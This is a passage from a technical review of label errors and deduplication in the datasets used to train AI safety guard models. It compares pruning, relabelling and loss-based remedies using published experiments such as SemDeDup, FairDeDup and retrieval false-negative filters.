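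Existing labeling errors may more often mark harmless text as harmful than the reverse. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that when the guard flagged a prompt that a benchmark had labeled safe, the label was usually right. Most of the 731 labels that the company judged wrong were therefore on harmless prompts labeled harmful. Zhu and colleagues' method mostly proposed the opposite correction, from non-toxic to toxic. It proposed this for 903 of the 1,000 flagged comments that people checked, but the checkers agreed with only 38% of those changes, compared with 75% of the changes to non-toxic.

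### Four causes

Audits usually count conflicts without identifying their causes, but the right remedy depends on the cause.

Careless labelling errors are the easiest to fix because a second look is enough. In one BeaverTails exchange, a user asks how to hack Amazon for free books and the assistant answers that there is no legal way to do it, yet the exchange is labelled unsafe. The annotator either made a mistake or judged only the question instead of the whole exchange.

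Some texts are ambiguous even to a careful reader with the rules at hand. In the HateXplain sample relabelled by Arhin and colleagues, two annotators agreed on 81% of texts, but five agreed unanimously on only 56%. Giving such texts a single label hides the ambiguity. In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate ambiguity from error in a pool of 1.9 million safety examples. They used a language model to relabel each example, and if its label differed from the original, they ran it three more times. When all three runs supported a new label, experts reviewed the change. When the runs disagreed, the example was relabelled "Borderline". This approach is sensible, although disagreement between runs may also mean that the model is bad at the task.

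They kept 58% of the pool, but the other 42% weren't necessarily mislabeled. The procedure they describe discards an example only when experts reject a unanimous new label. Experts would have had to read and reject nearly 800,000 of these labels to account for the whole loss, so other filtering probably removed most of the missing examples.

Different labelling policies are the third cause. Jigsaw's collection scores each comment by the share of annotators who found it toxic. Zhu and colleagues labelled comments toxic at a score of 0.3 or higher, while Arhin and colleagues used 0.5, so a comment with a score of 0.4 has opposite labels in the two studies. Arhin and colleagues also labelled their SBIC sample under two rules. The strict rule counted any text containing an offensive word as offensive, while the relaxed rule let annotators consider how the text might be meant. The two sets of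 labels matched for only 59% of the texts.

Some of the "errors" an auditor finds may be differences in policy, as in HaloGuard's review. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes a guard that looks up written rules before judging a text. The paper lists a reply about treating diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs as wrongly labelled safe, because it breaks a rule against misleading information in a policy from MLCommons, an industry group. The original annotators may have been looking for other kinds of harm. The remedy is to choose one policy and relabel everything under it.

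Missing context is the fourth cause. *HoloAegis* (2026) measures its effect in BeaverTails, whose labels were meant for replies. The paper compares how well a guard separates safe from unsafe examples using either the prompt or the reply. For illegal acts, the AUC was 0.80 on prompts and 0.83 on replies. For sexual content, it was slightly higher on prompts (0.96 against 0.95), because the wording of the question usually reveals the subject. These gaps are small, and may be partly because replies are easier to judge. *Protect* cites controlled studies in which annotators who ignored the context mislabelled about 5% of posts.

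Adding context doesn't always change the label. Arhin and colleagues asked whether a text would still be offensive if a member of the group it mentions had written it. The answers matched the relaxed labels for 96% to 100% of texts. When missing context would change the label, a developer should restore it or drop the example, because no label is right for the text alone.

### Why the number of conflicts does not measure harm

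Suppose a training set contains 1,000 unsafe prompts in 100 groups of ten paraphrases, and 100 of the prompts are wrongly labelled safe. If each group contains one wrong label, an audit will find 900 conflicting pairs, but a guard that cannot tell the paraphrases apart will still block all 1,000 prompts because nine of the ten labels in each group are right. If the wrong labels instead make up all the labels in ten groups, the audit will find no conflicts within groups, and the guard will let those 100 prompts through.

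Zhu and colleagues' training experiments also show that label conflicts and harm are only loosely related. They trained BERT and GPT-2 on the original labels and again on the corrected ones. The table gives the change in accuracy on test examples whose original and corrected labels agreed.

| Dataset | Labels flagged | BERT, change in points | GPT-2, change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | 4.5% | +1.1 | +0.8 |
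| BeaverTails | 7.0% | +0.4 | +1.0 |
| Red-Team | 12.4% | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Harmless | 15.1% | +15.2 | +9.3 |

Red-Team had nearly three times as many flagged labels as SafeRLHF, but correcting them helped less. Correction greatly improved results on Harmless because splitting the pairs had made its original labels almost random, and models trained on those labels scored about 50%. The experiment changed labels without deleting any examples, so it tests correction, not pruning. It also excludes test examples with disputed labels, where a guard trained on corrected labels would probably differ most from one trained on the originals.

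## Pruning procedures: how close examples are found and what is done with them

After an audit, a developer has to decide which examples to delete, relabel or keep. Most published procedures come from work on pretraining data, which has no safety labels, so their deletion rules don't use labels.

### SemDeDup

Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, describe a widely copied procedure with five steps:

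1. Embed: an encoder turns every example into an embedding. Abbas and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, for pictures and a small language model for text.
2. Cluster: an algorithm called k-means divides the embeddings into k clusters, each with a centre that is the average of its members.
3. Compare: the program computes the cosine similarity of every pair within each cluster.
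4. Apply a threshold: two examples count as duplicates if their similarity is at least 1 − ε, where ε is a chosen tolerance.
5. Choose the survivor: from each group of duplicates, the program keeps the example least similar to the cluster's centre and deletes the rest.

Clustering makes the search practical by limiting comparisons to examples in the same cluster. If k-means divides a million examples into 1,000 clusters of 1,000 examples each, every cluster has 499,500 pairs, so the search takes about 5 × 10⁸ comparisons instead of 5 × 10¹¹. On LAION-440M, a collection of 440 million captioned web images, using 50,000 clusters cut the number of comparisons from 1.9 × 10¹⁷ to 4.6 × 10¹².

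However, the program never compares examples in different clusters, so it can miss duplicates. Abbas and colleagues estimate that with 50,000 clusters they found 94.6% of duplicates at a threshold that kept 63% of the images, and 89.0% at a looser one that kept 40%. They counted only duplicates in each cluster's 20 nearest neighbours, so the true shares may be lower. In a safety dataset, the word "holiday" might put the mislabelled paraphrase in a cluster about travel, and the program would never compare it with the burglary prompt. Searching the five nearest clusters as well would raise the million-example total to at most 5.5 × 10⁹ comparisons, still about 1% of all pairs.

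SemDeDup reduces the computing needed for training, as Abbas and colleagues designed it to do. Training an image model on half of LAION-440M took half as long and lowered its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, only from 68.7% to 68.3%. The savings on web text were smaller, at 10% to 15% of the computing. On that text, the tightest thresholds mostly removed pages built from the same template, such as placeholder pages that differed only in a person's name. Losing a few of those pages barely affects a language model. In a safety dataset, however, a one-word difference may decide the label.

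### How the survivor rule picks a label

Suppose the burglary prompt, its mislabelled paraphrase and the lockout prompt fall in the same cluster, with these invented similarities:

| Prompt and label | To burglary prompt | To paraphrase | To lockout prompt | To cluster centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary (unsafe) | 1 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Paraphrase (safe, wrong) | 0.82 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
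| Lockout (safe) | 0.85 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.74 |

The published pseudocode sorts each cluster from the farthest example to the closest, then deletes every example that is too similar to an earlier one. The lockout prompt comes first and stays. With a threshold of 0.80, the paraphrase also stays, because its similarity to the lockout prompt is only 0.65. The burglary prompt comes last and is too similar to both, so the program deletes it. The two remaining prompts are both labeled "safe", one of them wrongly.

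Sorting the cluster the other way reverses the outcome, because the burglary prompt now comes first and the program deletes the other two, leaving only the "unsafe" label. In both cases, distance from the centre determines which label remains. Under the default order, the program deletes the burglary prompt even at a stricter threshold of 0.84, because it still matches the lockout prompt.

The default order could keep wrong labels more often than a random choice would, because unusual wording tends to put a text far from the centre of its cluster, and a labelling model may also make more mistakes on unusual wording.

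Abbas and colleagues found that it made little difference which duplicate SemDeDup kept. They compared three rules on LAION-440M, keeping 40% of the images under each. ImageNet accuracy was 66.9% when they kept the example farthest from the cluster centre, 66.9% when they chose at random and 66.7% when they kept the closest. But they matched images and ignored the captions, and they treat mislabelled examples as a separate problem, "misleading data", which SemDeDup does not address.

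Even without labels, which duplicate is kept can matter in ways that overall accuracy doesn't show. In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) kept SemDeDup's search and changed only the last step, choosing which duplicate to keep. They wrote 110 descriptions of people by age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity. Within each cluster, their program finds the description that the images kept so far match least, then keeps the image from the next group of duplicates that matches that description best.

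Slyman and colleagues removed half of LAION-400M with SemDeDup and, separately, with FairDeDup, then trained a model on each result. Both models put the right ImageNet class among their top five guesses 89.7% of the time, against 89.9% for a model trained on the full dataset. They then tested how well the models recognised 52 classes of people, such as occupations, and compared recall for masculine-looking and feminine-looking people. The largest gap in any class was 0.303 with the full data. It rose 14% to 0.346 with SemDeDup and fell 2% to 0.298 with FairDeDup.

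The largest of 52 gaps is a noisy measure, and FairDeDup did not always do better than SemDeDup. The average gap between middle-aged and younger people grew from 0.063 to 0.075 with FairDeDup and shrank to 0.059 with SemDeDup. Still, two pruned datasets of the same size gave the same overall accuracy but different results for particular groups. Pruning could harm a guard in a similar way. If it removed most lockout-type prompts, the guard could get worse at handling them while its score on a benchmark with few such prompts barely changed.

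### A label-aware version

A developer can keep SemDeDup's search and replace its last step with one that uses the labels. None of the pipelines described below runs exactly this procedure, but most of its parts are in use somewhere.

1. Choose one labelling policy, and define an example's full input as the text plus whatever else its label depends on, such as the reply or the earlier conversation.
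2. Remove exact copies whose full inputs and labels both match. MinHash can also find near-copies cheaply at this stage.
3. Embed the full inputs, cluster them, and compare each example with the others in its own cluster and the nearest few clusters.
4. Link every pair whose similarity is above the threshold, and form groups from the links.
5. If all the labels in a group agree, keep one example.
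6. If the labels differ, apply a rule for mixed groups.

There are four obvious rules for mixed groups. This is what each would do to a group containing the three prompts above:

| Rule | Burglary prompt | Paraphrase | Lockout prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the group | Deleted | Deleted | Deleted |
| Use the majority label | Becomes safe | Stays safe | Stays safe |
| Ask a judge (who answers correctly) | Stays unsafe | Becomes unsafe | Stays safe |
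| Keep everything as contrast pairs | Stays unsafe | Stays safe | Stays safe |

Dropping mixed groups is the simplest rule, and it wastes the most data. Suppose each label has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. A group of ten true paraphrases then has about a 40% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.95¹⁰), so the rule deletes about 40% of such groups to remove the 5% of labels that are wrong. Larger groups are more likely to be deleted, and they may cover the requests that developers thought most important. In the earlier example of 100 groups of ten paraphrases with one wrong label each, this rule would delete all 1,000 prompts.

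A majority vote would fix all 100 of those errors. It works well when a group contains only paraphrases and the errors are independent. It cannot break a tie in a group of two, and it fails when one labelling model made the same mistake on most of the group. Its worst failure is in the table, where the lockout prompt's correct "safe" and the paraphrase's wrong "safe" outvote the only correct "unsafe". Nearest-neighbour label-error detection has the same weakness.

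A judge, whether a person or a language model, can tell these cases apart by deciding whether the difference between the texts matters under the policy and, if it doesn't, which label is right for both. The rule's accuracy depends on the judge. A model that tends to make the same mistakes as the original labeller will approve the original errors, and a judge that follows a different policy will introduce new ones.

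Keeping every example preserves the lockout prompt but also the mislabelled paraphrase, and a contrastive loss would train on that error as if it were a useful distinction. This rule is safe only after someone has confirmed that the texts differ in a way that justifies their different labels.

Keeping one example from each group can preserve a labeling error even when the group's labels agree. If all the labels are wrong, the remaining example's label is wrong too, and only checking each example on its own could reveal the error.

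The keep-one rule can also unbalance the classes. For example, if a set has 10,000 unsafe prompts in groups of ten paraphrases and 10,000 safe prompts with no duplicates, pruning leaves 1,000 unsafe prompts and all 10,000 safe ones. To restore the balance, a developer would have to reweight the classes or keep more than one example per group.

Paraphrases with the same correct label can be useful. Pinneri and Louizos found that guard models can change their verdict when only the wording changes, and varied wording in the training data is an obvious remedy. The pipeline in *SEA-Guard* adds paraphrases to stop the guard from relying on keywords. A second model checks each rewritten prompt and discards it if the meaning has changed. Applying the keep-one rule afterwards would delete all but one version of each prompt, so for true paraphrases with one agreed label, keeping several versions may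 be better.

### Chains of similar texts

Step 4 of the label-aware version hides a difficulty, because similarity does not carry over from pair to pair. Consider four prompts:

- How do I break into a house?
- How do I break into my house?
- How do I get into my house without a key?
- How do I get a new key for my house?

Each prompt is close to the next, but the first is about burglary and the last is about a locksmith. If a program puts every linked pair in the same group, all four end up together. The group then has mixed labels, even though all of them may be correct.

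At a cosine threshold of 0.95, each link in a chain can span an angle of about 18 degrees. Two links can therefore join texts 36 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.81, and five can join texts at right angles. At a threshold of 0.80, each link can span 37 degrees, so two links can join texts with a cosine of 0.28. These are worst cases, but large machine-generated datasets contain many intermediate wordings, so a single group can grow to cover a whole topic.

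SemDeDup's pseudocode has a similar problem because it deletes any example that is too similar to an earlier one, even if it has already deleted the earlier one. If it processed the four prompts in the order above, it would delete the second for matching the first, the third for matching the second, and the fourth for matching the third. The locksmith question would be deleted even though nothing similar to it remained in the set.

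The program can prevent this by comparing each example only with those it has already kept. It would keep the first prompt, delete the second, keep the third because it is not close to the first, and delete the fourth. The result still depends on the order, but every deleted example has a close match among the examples kept. Slyman and colleagues limit chains differently, by choosing one image at a time and grouping only the images within the threshold of it. Any two images in a group are therefore at most two links apart.

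A third option is to require every pair in a group to pass the threshold. This keeps groups tight but splits some real sets of paraphrases, and a split can separate a mislabeled example from the correctly labeled ones that would have made the error visible.

### Why thresholds do not transfer

Published thresholds vary widely. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a cosine similarity of 0.95 for images, while *Fine-T2I* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.80 for prompts written for image generators. *GSM-SEM* (2026), which presents a method for generating new versions of benchmark questions, uses 0.85 and calls it a widely recognised cut-off. It supports this partly with papers from 2003 and 2011, before modern sentence encoders existed.

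Kim and colleagues' measurements showed that the same cosine can indicate different degrees of similarity with different encoders. The table converts three round cosine thresholds to their rescaled measure, on which random pairs average 0 and identical pairs score 1.

| Encoder | Cosine of 0.70 | Cosine of 0.80 | Cosine of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sup-SimCSE | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| ST5-Base | −0.07 | 0.29 | 0.82 |
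| text-embedding-3-large | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| LLM2vec-Mistral | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.92 |

A similarity threshold of 0.80 is less than a third of the way from a random pair's score to an identical pair's score with ST5-Base, but more than three quarters of the way with text-embedding-3-large.

The average similarity between an unsafe prompt and the closest of GPT-4's safe edits was above 0.70 for every encoder in the table except text-embedding-3-large. It was above 0.80 only for ST5-Base, and below 0.95 for all four encoders. A threshold of 0.95 would therefore keep most of these contrast pairs, but it would probably also miss most paraphrases that replace the original words.

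The meaning of a similarity threshold depends on the data as well as the encoder. Ma and colleagues used a small encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, on single prompts. Armingaud and Besançon (2025), in *ManufactuBERT*, used the same encoder on web documents about manufacturing, but cut long documents into chunks and averaged the chunks' embeddings. They set a distance threshold of 0.15, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.85 if distance means one minus cosine. Averaging blurs the details of a long document, so a cosine of 0.85 between two documents does not mean they are as alike as two short prompts with the same score.

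Ma and colleagues' threshold cut 44.8 million machine-written prompts to 5.6 million, a loss of 88%. They had rejected MinHash because it would delete prompts that share a template but differ in an important detail. Their concern was sound, but Frias's tests suggest that embeddings have the same weakness. Losing some of those details is tolerable in a dataset of pictures, but a guard's developer who deleted 88% of the training prompts this way could lose many of the useful contrasts.

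Abbas and colleagues chose their thresholds to reach a target dataset size. They ran SemDeDup on 10% of the clusters with two values of ε, estimated by interpolation which value would leave the desired amount of data, and tried again. On LAION-440M, a similarity threshold of 0.97 left 72% of the images, 0.93 left 63% and 0.74 left 20%. The same thresholds left different shares of their web text. Because these thresholds were chosen for how much data they keep, a developer who reuses one learns little about whether two texts mean the same thing.

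It is better to measure what the similarity scores mean for the encoder and data at hand. Spiesberger and colleagues did this for their programming problems, using 128,408 pairs of training and test texts. Fewer than 1% of pairs with a cosine below about 0.35 were duplicates, and they suggest a practical threshold between 0.5 and 0.6. That range would be far too low for ST5-Base, and their definition of a duplicate was broad, so their threshold transfers no better than the others. A guard's developer could still use their method, sampling pairs with different labels at each level of similarity, having people read them, and counting the mislabelled paraphrases and the contrast pairs separately. If the two kinds are mixed at every level, no threshold will separate them, and people will need to read all the flagged pairs.

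### What counts as the same example

Even exact matching goes wrong if the program matches the wrong thing. The clearest case is in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026), which trained models to decide whether a piece of evidence supports a claim containing a number. It used VitaminC, a dataset that pairs each claim with two versions of a Wikipedia sentence, from before and after an edit. A changed number in the evidence can turn the same claim from true to false.

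Their usual pipeline removed any example whose claim had already appeared. On VitaminC, this cut 16,000 training examples to 7,987 because it discarded one example from each pair. When they removed an example only if its claim had already appeared with the same label, 15,952 remained. The same change made a difference of only 234 examples in their other training set, where most claims appear only once.

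A model trained on the pairs Aarnes and Setty kept judged both versions correctly in 96.6% of test pairs, compared with 84.3% before training. They don't report training a model on the 7,987 examples, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the text-only rule would have lowered this score. But the rule would have removed the contrast they wanted the model to learn.

Matching on text and label is a quick fix, but it also has two faults. It keeps both examples when the same claim appears twice with the same evidence and opposite labels, even though at least one label must be wrong. It also deletes an example when two different pieces of evidence support the same claim. Matching on the full input, here the claim plus the evidence, avoids both problems. Matches with the same label are then true duplicates, and someone should resolve any whose labels contradict each other.

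In BeaverTails, too, a program that matched only the questions would treat a polite refusal and a set of burglary instructions as duplicates.

*PSG-Agent* (2025) describes a guard that takes the user's personality and circumstances into account. To remove near-copies, its pipeline compares runs of three characters and deletes an example only if, compared with an earlier one, its query has a Jaccard overlap above 0.80 and its user profile has an overlap above 0.92. The same question from two quite different users therefore stays in the set twice, and the two examples may correctly have different labels. Like other character filters with similar thresholds, it would miss mislabelled paraphrases.

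*Shieldstral* goes furthest in making context part of the input. Its guard receives the text along with an instruction and a yes-or-no question about the policy, so the same text can correctly be labeled "yes" for one question and "no" for another. To make such pairs, a language model rewrites a safe text so that it breaks one rule but not a closely related one, then writes a question about each rule. This produced about 4.4 million examples.

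The instruction also sets how strict the guard should be. Shieldstral uses separate instructions for each source dataset, with a strict standard for jailbreaks and a lenient one for ordinary dialogue. Two datasets with different standards can therefore label the same text differently without contradiction, because the guard receives a different instruction with each. This resolves many of the conflicts that come from merging policies, and no examples have to be deleted. It doesn't fix labeling mistakes, so if the paraphrase and the burglary prompt have different labels but come with the same question and instruction, one of the labels is still wrong.

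### What safety pipelines do

Wang and colleagues removed duplicates before any image had a safety label. They collected more than 200 million photographs and added machine-generated images. They grouped images with a CLIP similarity above 0.95 and kept the highest-quality image from each group, which was labeled later. Because duplicates were removed before labeling, no group could contain conflicting labels.

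Developers who pool labelled text could copy this order by pruning first and then relabelling what remains under one policy. The new labels would replace the old ones, so an example's label would no longer depend on an arbitrary rule about which duplicate to keep. Pruning could still break up contrast pairs, though. If the burglary and lockout prompts were similar enough to match, it would remove one of them before anyone could see that their labels should differ.

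In *SafeAtlas-VL*, much of the contrast between examples comes from text added after the images were filtered. Language models wrote four requests for each image and four replies to each request, so the same image can appear in both safe and unsafe examples. Running the image filter again on the finished set, without considering the text, would remove those contrasts.

Wang and colleagues handled disagreement about labels differently for images than for requests and replies. Two language models judged each image, and the pipeline discarded the image's label when they disagreed. For requests and replies, three guard models voted. One had three possible verdicts and the others had two, and Wang and colleagues mapped the 12 possible combinations to five levels from clearly safe to clearly unsafe. An example on which the guards disagree stays in the set with an intermediate level. People who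 checked 4,500 finished examples judged 94.3% of them correct. In a separate check, people compared pairs of examples from neighbouring levels and picked the higher-level one as riskier only 61.8% of the time, so the fine gradations are less dependable than the extremes.

*SEA-Guard* describes a step called deduplication that compares no two texts. It looks for examples whose label a very crude model can guess from single words. The crude model gives each word v a weight for each label y:

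w = p(v, y) ln [ p(v, y) / (p(v) p(y)) ]

Here p(v, y) is the share of examples that contain the word v and have the label y, p(v) is the share that contain the word, and p(y) is the share that have the label. The weight is high when a common word appears with one label much more often than it would by chance. The model scores a text by adding the weights of its words, ignoring their order.

The program then deletes the 0.2% of examples whose correct label the crude model predicts most confidently, recomputes the weights and repeats, for up to 100 rounds. It stops early once the model's confidence is close to chance. This reduced the set from 1 million to 870,000 examples per language, which corresponds to about 70 rounds.

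This filter has almost the opposite effect to SemDeDup on the running example. If "break into" mostly appears in unsafe prompts, the crude model will confidently label the burglary prompt unsafe, so that prompt is a candidate for deletion. The lockout prompt contains the same words but is labeled "safe", so the crude model gets it wrong and the program keeps it. The filter therefore protects contrast pairs without searching for them.

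Unfortunately, the filter keeps wrongly labeled examples for the same reason. If the word "uninvited" suggests danger, the crude model won't predict the paraphrase's "safe" label, so the filter will keep the paraphrase. If 5% of the million labels were wrong and the filter kept all of them, their share would rise to 5.7%. The filter also doesn't reliably remove duplicates, because two identical texts with the same label get the same score, so it normally deletes both or neither.

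*SEA-Guard* therefore depends on its other checks to catch wrong labels. A language model judged every prompt ten times, and the pipeline averaged the verdicts into a score. The pipeline kept a prompt only if the resulting label matched the one the prompt was written to have. People then reviewed 100 examples each, 3,200 in all, and rated about 8%, mostly in Burmese, as poor in both writing and labelling.

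Shieldstral's developers check labels directly, using an open language model to classify each example from the public datasets and removing those where its label differs from the dataset's. The check needs no embeddings, threshold or groups. It can catch the mislabelled paraphrase even if no search would pair it with the burglary prompt, as well as a whole group of paraphrases that share the same wrong label.

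Deleting every example whose label differs from a model's judgment also removes some correctly labeled data, and how much depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong, and the model judges 90% of examples correctly, whether or not their labels are right. In a set of 1,000 examples, the developer would delete 180, half of them correctly labeled. The remaining 820 would contain ten errors, so the error rate would fall from 10% to 1.2%.

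The good examples removed would disproportionately be prompts that look dangerous but are harmless, or the reverse, because a model is most likely to misjudge those. If it got only 70% of the labels in contrast pairs right, the check would remove 30% of the correctly labelled examples in those pairs. People could save many of them by reviewing the disagreements before deletion, which in the example above means reading 180 prompts instead of 1,000.

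## Experiments in retrieval and image classification: removing or correcting false negatives

Search experiments are the closest direct test of whether removing or correcting conflicting labels improves a contrastively trained model. A search encoder is trained on a query (the anchor), a passage that answers it (the positive), and other passages (the negatives). Some of these negatives are false negatives, meaning that they also answer the query.

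*ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from MS MARCO, a large collection of web searches. For the query "what are normal numbers for glaucoma", the positive passage gives normal eye pressure as 12 to 21 millimetres of mercury, and two of the negatives give it as 10 to 21. The three passages give almost the same answer, yet training pulls the query towards the first and away from the other two.

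Retrieval datasets contain false negatives because annotators read only a few passages for each query, and every unmarked passage counts as a negative. Randomly chosen negatives are rarely correct answers, but developers prefer hard negatives, which are the highest-scoring unmarked passages. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) cites an estimate from RocketQA, an earlier search system, that 70% of the top-ranked unmarked passages are correct.

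### Dropping negatives that score too high

*NV-Retriever* (Moreira, Osmulski and colleagues, 2024) popularised a filter that uses a separate "teacher" encoder to score the positive and each candidate negative against the query. The filter drops any candidate that scores above 95% of the positive's score. If the positive scores 0.80, the limit is 0.76, and a lower-scoring positive gives a lower limit.

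They compared this filter with four other ways of choosing hard negatives. The table gives nDCG@10 on a scale from 0 to 100, which is higher when an encoder ranks correct passages near the top of its first ten results. The first two columns are averages over three test collections, and the last is an average over 15, after training on 728,160 examples.

| Choice of hard negatives | E5-large | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B, large run |
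|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring, no filter | 54.1 | 62.1 | 51.4 |
| Skip the ten highest | 57.0 | 63.4 | 54.7 |
| Drop scores above 0.7 | 57.6 | 61.8 | 55.8 |
| Drop scores above the positive's minus 0.05 | 58.4 | 64.6 | 59.8 |
| Drop scores above 95% of the positive's | 58.6 | 64.8 | 60.6 |

The 95% filter added 9.1 points in the large run. Nearly half of that gain came from two medical collections, whose scores each rose by about 32 points. The average gain on the other 13 was 5.6 points, which is still large. Moreira and colleagues chose the settings using scores on the same three collections that the first two columns cover, so those columns slightly overstate how well every filter works.

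A language model judged that 38.8% of the unfiltered negatives for one training set, and 47% for another, were relevant to their queries. The filters that use the positive's score cut those rates by 57% and 50%, to roughly 17% and 24%. Even unfiltered hard negatives did slightly better than random ones, which gave E5-large a score of 52.5, so the useful negatives helped more than the false ones hurt. Filtering then raised the score by more than twice as much as switching from random to unfiltered hard negatives had.

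Developers still use such filters. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which describes encoders for searching page images, keeps the 95% limit. *MedHEB* (2026), a benchmark of medical encoders, includes a model trained with a more lenient filter inside the loss. This filter ignores a negative only if it scores above the positive by a set margin. *Douyin Multimodal Embedding Model Technical Report* (2026) compares each negative with the positive passage instead of with the query, which is closer to searching for near-duplicates.

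However, a filter does not always help. In *What Really Works for Universal Multimodal Embeddings?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained encoders for images and text with the same model, data and tuned settings, changing only the contrastive method. The baseline used the other examples in each batch as negatives, and its top result was correct 65.1% of the time, averaged over 36 datasets.

| Change to the baseline | Top result correct |
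|---|---|
| None | 65.1% |
| Exclude likely false negatives (GloFND) | 64.3% |
| Give likely false negatives less weight (FN Risk) | 65.0% |
| Give close negatives more weight (LLaVE) | 63.9% |
| Give close negatives more weight (EGA) | 64.8% |
| Exclude the closest candidates, then fill batches with hard negatives (B3) | 69.0% |
| B3 with EGA | 68.6% |

Neither treatment of false negatives helped on its own. A language model sorted the encoders' mistakes, and with GloFND the share of top results that were related to the query but wrong rose from 17.2% to 18.8%. Li and colleagues explain that a similarity filter also removes real hard negatives without replacing them. B3 does replace them, and removing any one of its parts lowered its score.

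They also found that giving close negatives more weight lowered the score both times, and again when combined with B3, which fits the earlier calculations. The score fell because similarity indicates only how hard a negative is, not whether its label is right.

The share of negatives that were false probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. In the sets that Moreira and colleagues checked, 39% to 47% of the initial negatives were false. The other baseline took its negatives from ordinary batches, where false ones should be much rarer, so filtering could help less and could still remove useful negatives. A guard trained on ordinary shuffled batches is more like the second case.

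### Dropping compared with relabelling

In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared deletion with correction on the same data. They started with about 680,000 queries from seven datasets. GPT-4o-mini read each query with its positives and up to 25 of its negatives, looking for negatives that were really correct answers. GPT-4o then rechecked every query that GPT-4o-mini had flagged. GPT-4o found at least one false negative for 67% of the MS MARCO queries but only 3% of those in SciDocsRR, a dataset about scientific papers. Across all seven datasets, the figure was 52%.

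They then trained encoders on the original data and on three repaired versions. The "unseen" columns cover seven test collections whose subject areas were not in the training data.

| Treatment of false negatives | E5-base, 16 collections | E5-base, 7 unseen | Qwen2.5-7B, 16 collections | Qwen2.5-7B, 7 unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them in | 50.8 | 42.5 | 50.4 | 44.1 |
| Delete the whole query | 50.6 | 42.3 | not tested | not tested |
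| Delete only the false negatives | 51.1 | 43.1 | 50.2 | 43.3 |
| Relabel them as positives | 51.5 | 44.5 | 51.8 | 45.4 |

Relabelling scored highest in every column. Deleting only the false negatives slightly raised the small encoder's score and slightly lowered the large one's. Deleting whole queries removed more than half the training set but left the score almost unchanged, so the benefit of removing errors roughly offset the loss of good data. On a second benchmark, AIR-Bench, relabelling raised E5-base from 36.8 to 38.6, compared with 37.4 for deleting the false negatives and 36.4 for deleting whole queries.

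Relabelling improved E5-base only on the unseen collections. Its average on the other nine fell from 57.3 to 57.0, possibly because test collections, like the training data, can contain correct passages that aren't marked as correct, and an encoder loses points for finding them. Qwen2.5-7B improved on both groups.

The GPT-4o judge was far from perfect, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.39 against human labels on 670 pairs. For a query about which of two named titles is a food magazine, it accepted passages about other food magazines. Relabelling still helped, but a worse judge can cancel the benefit. When Choi and colleagues used the open model Qwen3-32B as the judge, E5-base scored 52.1. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, it scored 50.1, below the 50.8 for uncleaned data. Qwen3-8B changed too many negatives. Of the ten per query, it relabelled 3.1 and removed 3.9, compared with 1.6 and 2.2 for Qwen3-32B.

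Their method separates clear errors from doubtful cases. The judge copies any words that answer the query from each passage and ranks these extracts. The method relabels a negative as a positive if its extract ranks above the positive's, deletes it if the extract ranks below, and keeps it as a negative if the passage contains no answer. A larger encoder, LG-ANNA, scored 54.6 with the original data, 54.7 with deletion alone, 55.1 with relabelling alone and 55.4 with both.

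I would rely on those figures more than on the corresponding comparison for E5-base, where all 16 scores for relabelling alone are identical to those Thakur and colleagues published for deleting the false negatives found by GPT-4o-mini. Separate training runs would hardly ever agree to three decimals on 16 collections, so the relabelling scores were probably copied by mistake. The scores for uncleaned data also match the earlier paper's, so part of the gain to 52.1 may come from differences in training.

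None of these experiments measured gradients. Choi and colleagues write that false negatives cause conflicting gradients and unstable training, but their evidence is search accuracy. Moreira and colleagues come closer, with histograms showing that the 95% filter removes the highest losses. This result follows largely from the rule itself, because very high losses come from false negatives that score above the positive.

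### From passages to prompts

These filters work in search because a very close negative is often mislabeled. Most of those passages were labeled negative by default, because nobody had read them. In a safety dataset, a person or a model has usually judged both prompts, so two close prompts with different labels may be a contrast pair.

Suppose, as in the earlier clustering example, that the burglary prompt has a similarity of 0.82 to the mislabelled paraphrase and 0.85 to the lockout prompt. The 95% filter can't drop the paraphrase without also dropping the lockout prompt, because the lockout prompt scores higher. If the positive is another unsafe prompt with a similarity of 0.60, the limit is 0.57 and the filter drops both. If the positive's similarity is 0.92, the limit is 0.87 and the filter keeps both. Li and colleagues found extra mistakes after filtering, so a guard might make more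 mistakes too.

Dropping a negative also removes less than pruning does, because it removes only one comparison and the passage can still serve as a positive or negative for other queries. The equivalent in a guard's training would be to keep both the burglary prompt and the paraphrase in the dataset but stop the loss from pushing them apart. The paraphrase would still do harm as an anchor, because its label would still be wrong.

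Relabelling carries over better to guard training, because the judge reads the texts and can detect details such as whose house a prompt refers to. The gain may be smaller for a guard, though. A search query often has only one positive, so relabelling gives it extra correct answers as well as removing an incorrect training signal. A prompt in a large two-label batch already has many positives, so one more adds little.

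### Changing the loss and keeping the data

Another option is to leave the labels alone and use a loss that tolerates errors, so that wrong labels don't have to be identified. *An Inclusive Theoretical Framework of Robust Supervised Contrastive Loss against Label Noise* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a contrastive loss as noise-tolerant if the encoder that minimises its expected value on the noisy labels also minimises it on the correct ones.

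For two equally common classes, where each label is wrong with probability γ, they show that

noisy loss = (1 − 2γ)² × clean loss + [1 − (1 − 2γ)²] × random loss

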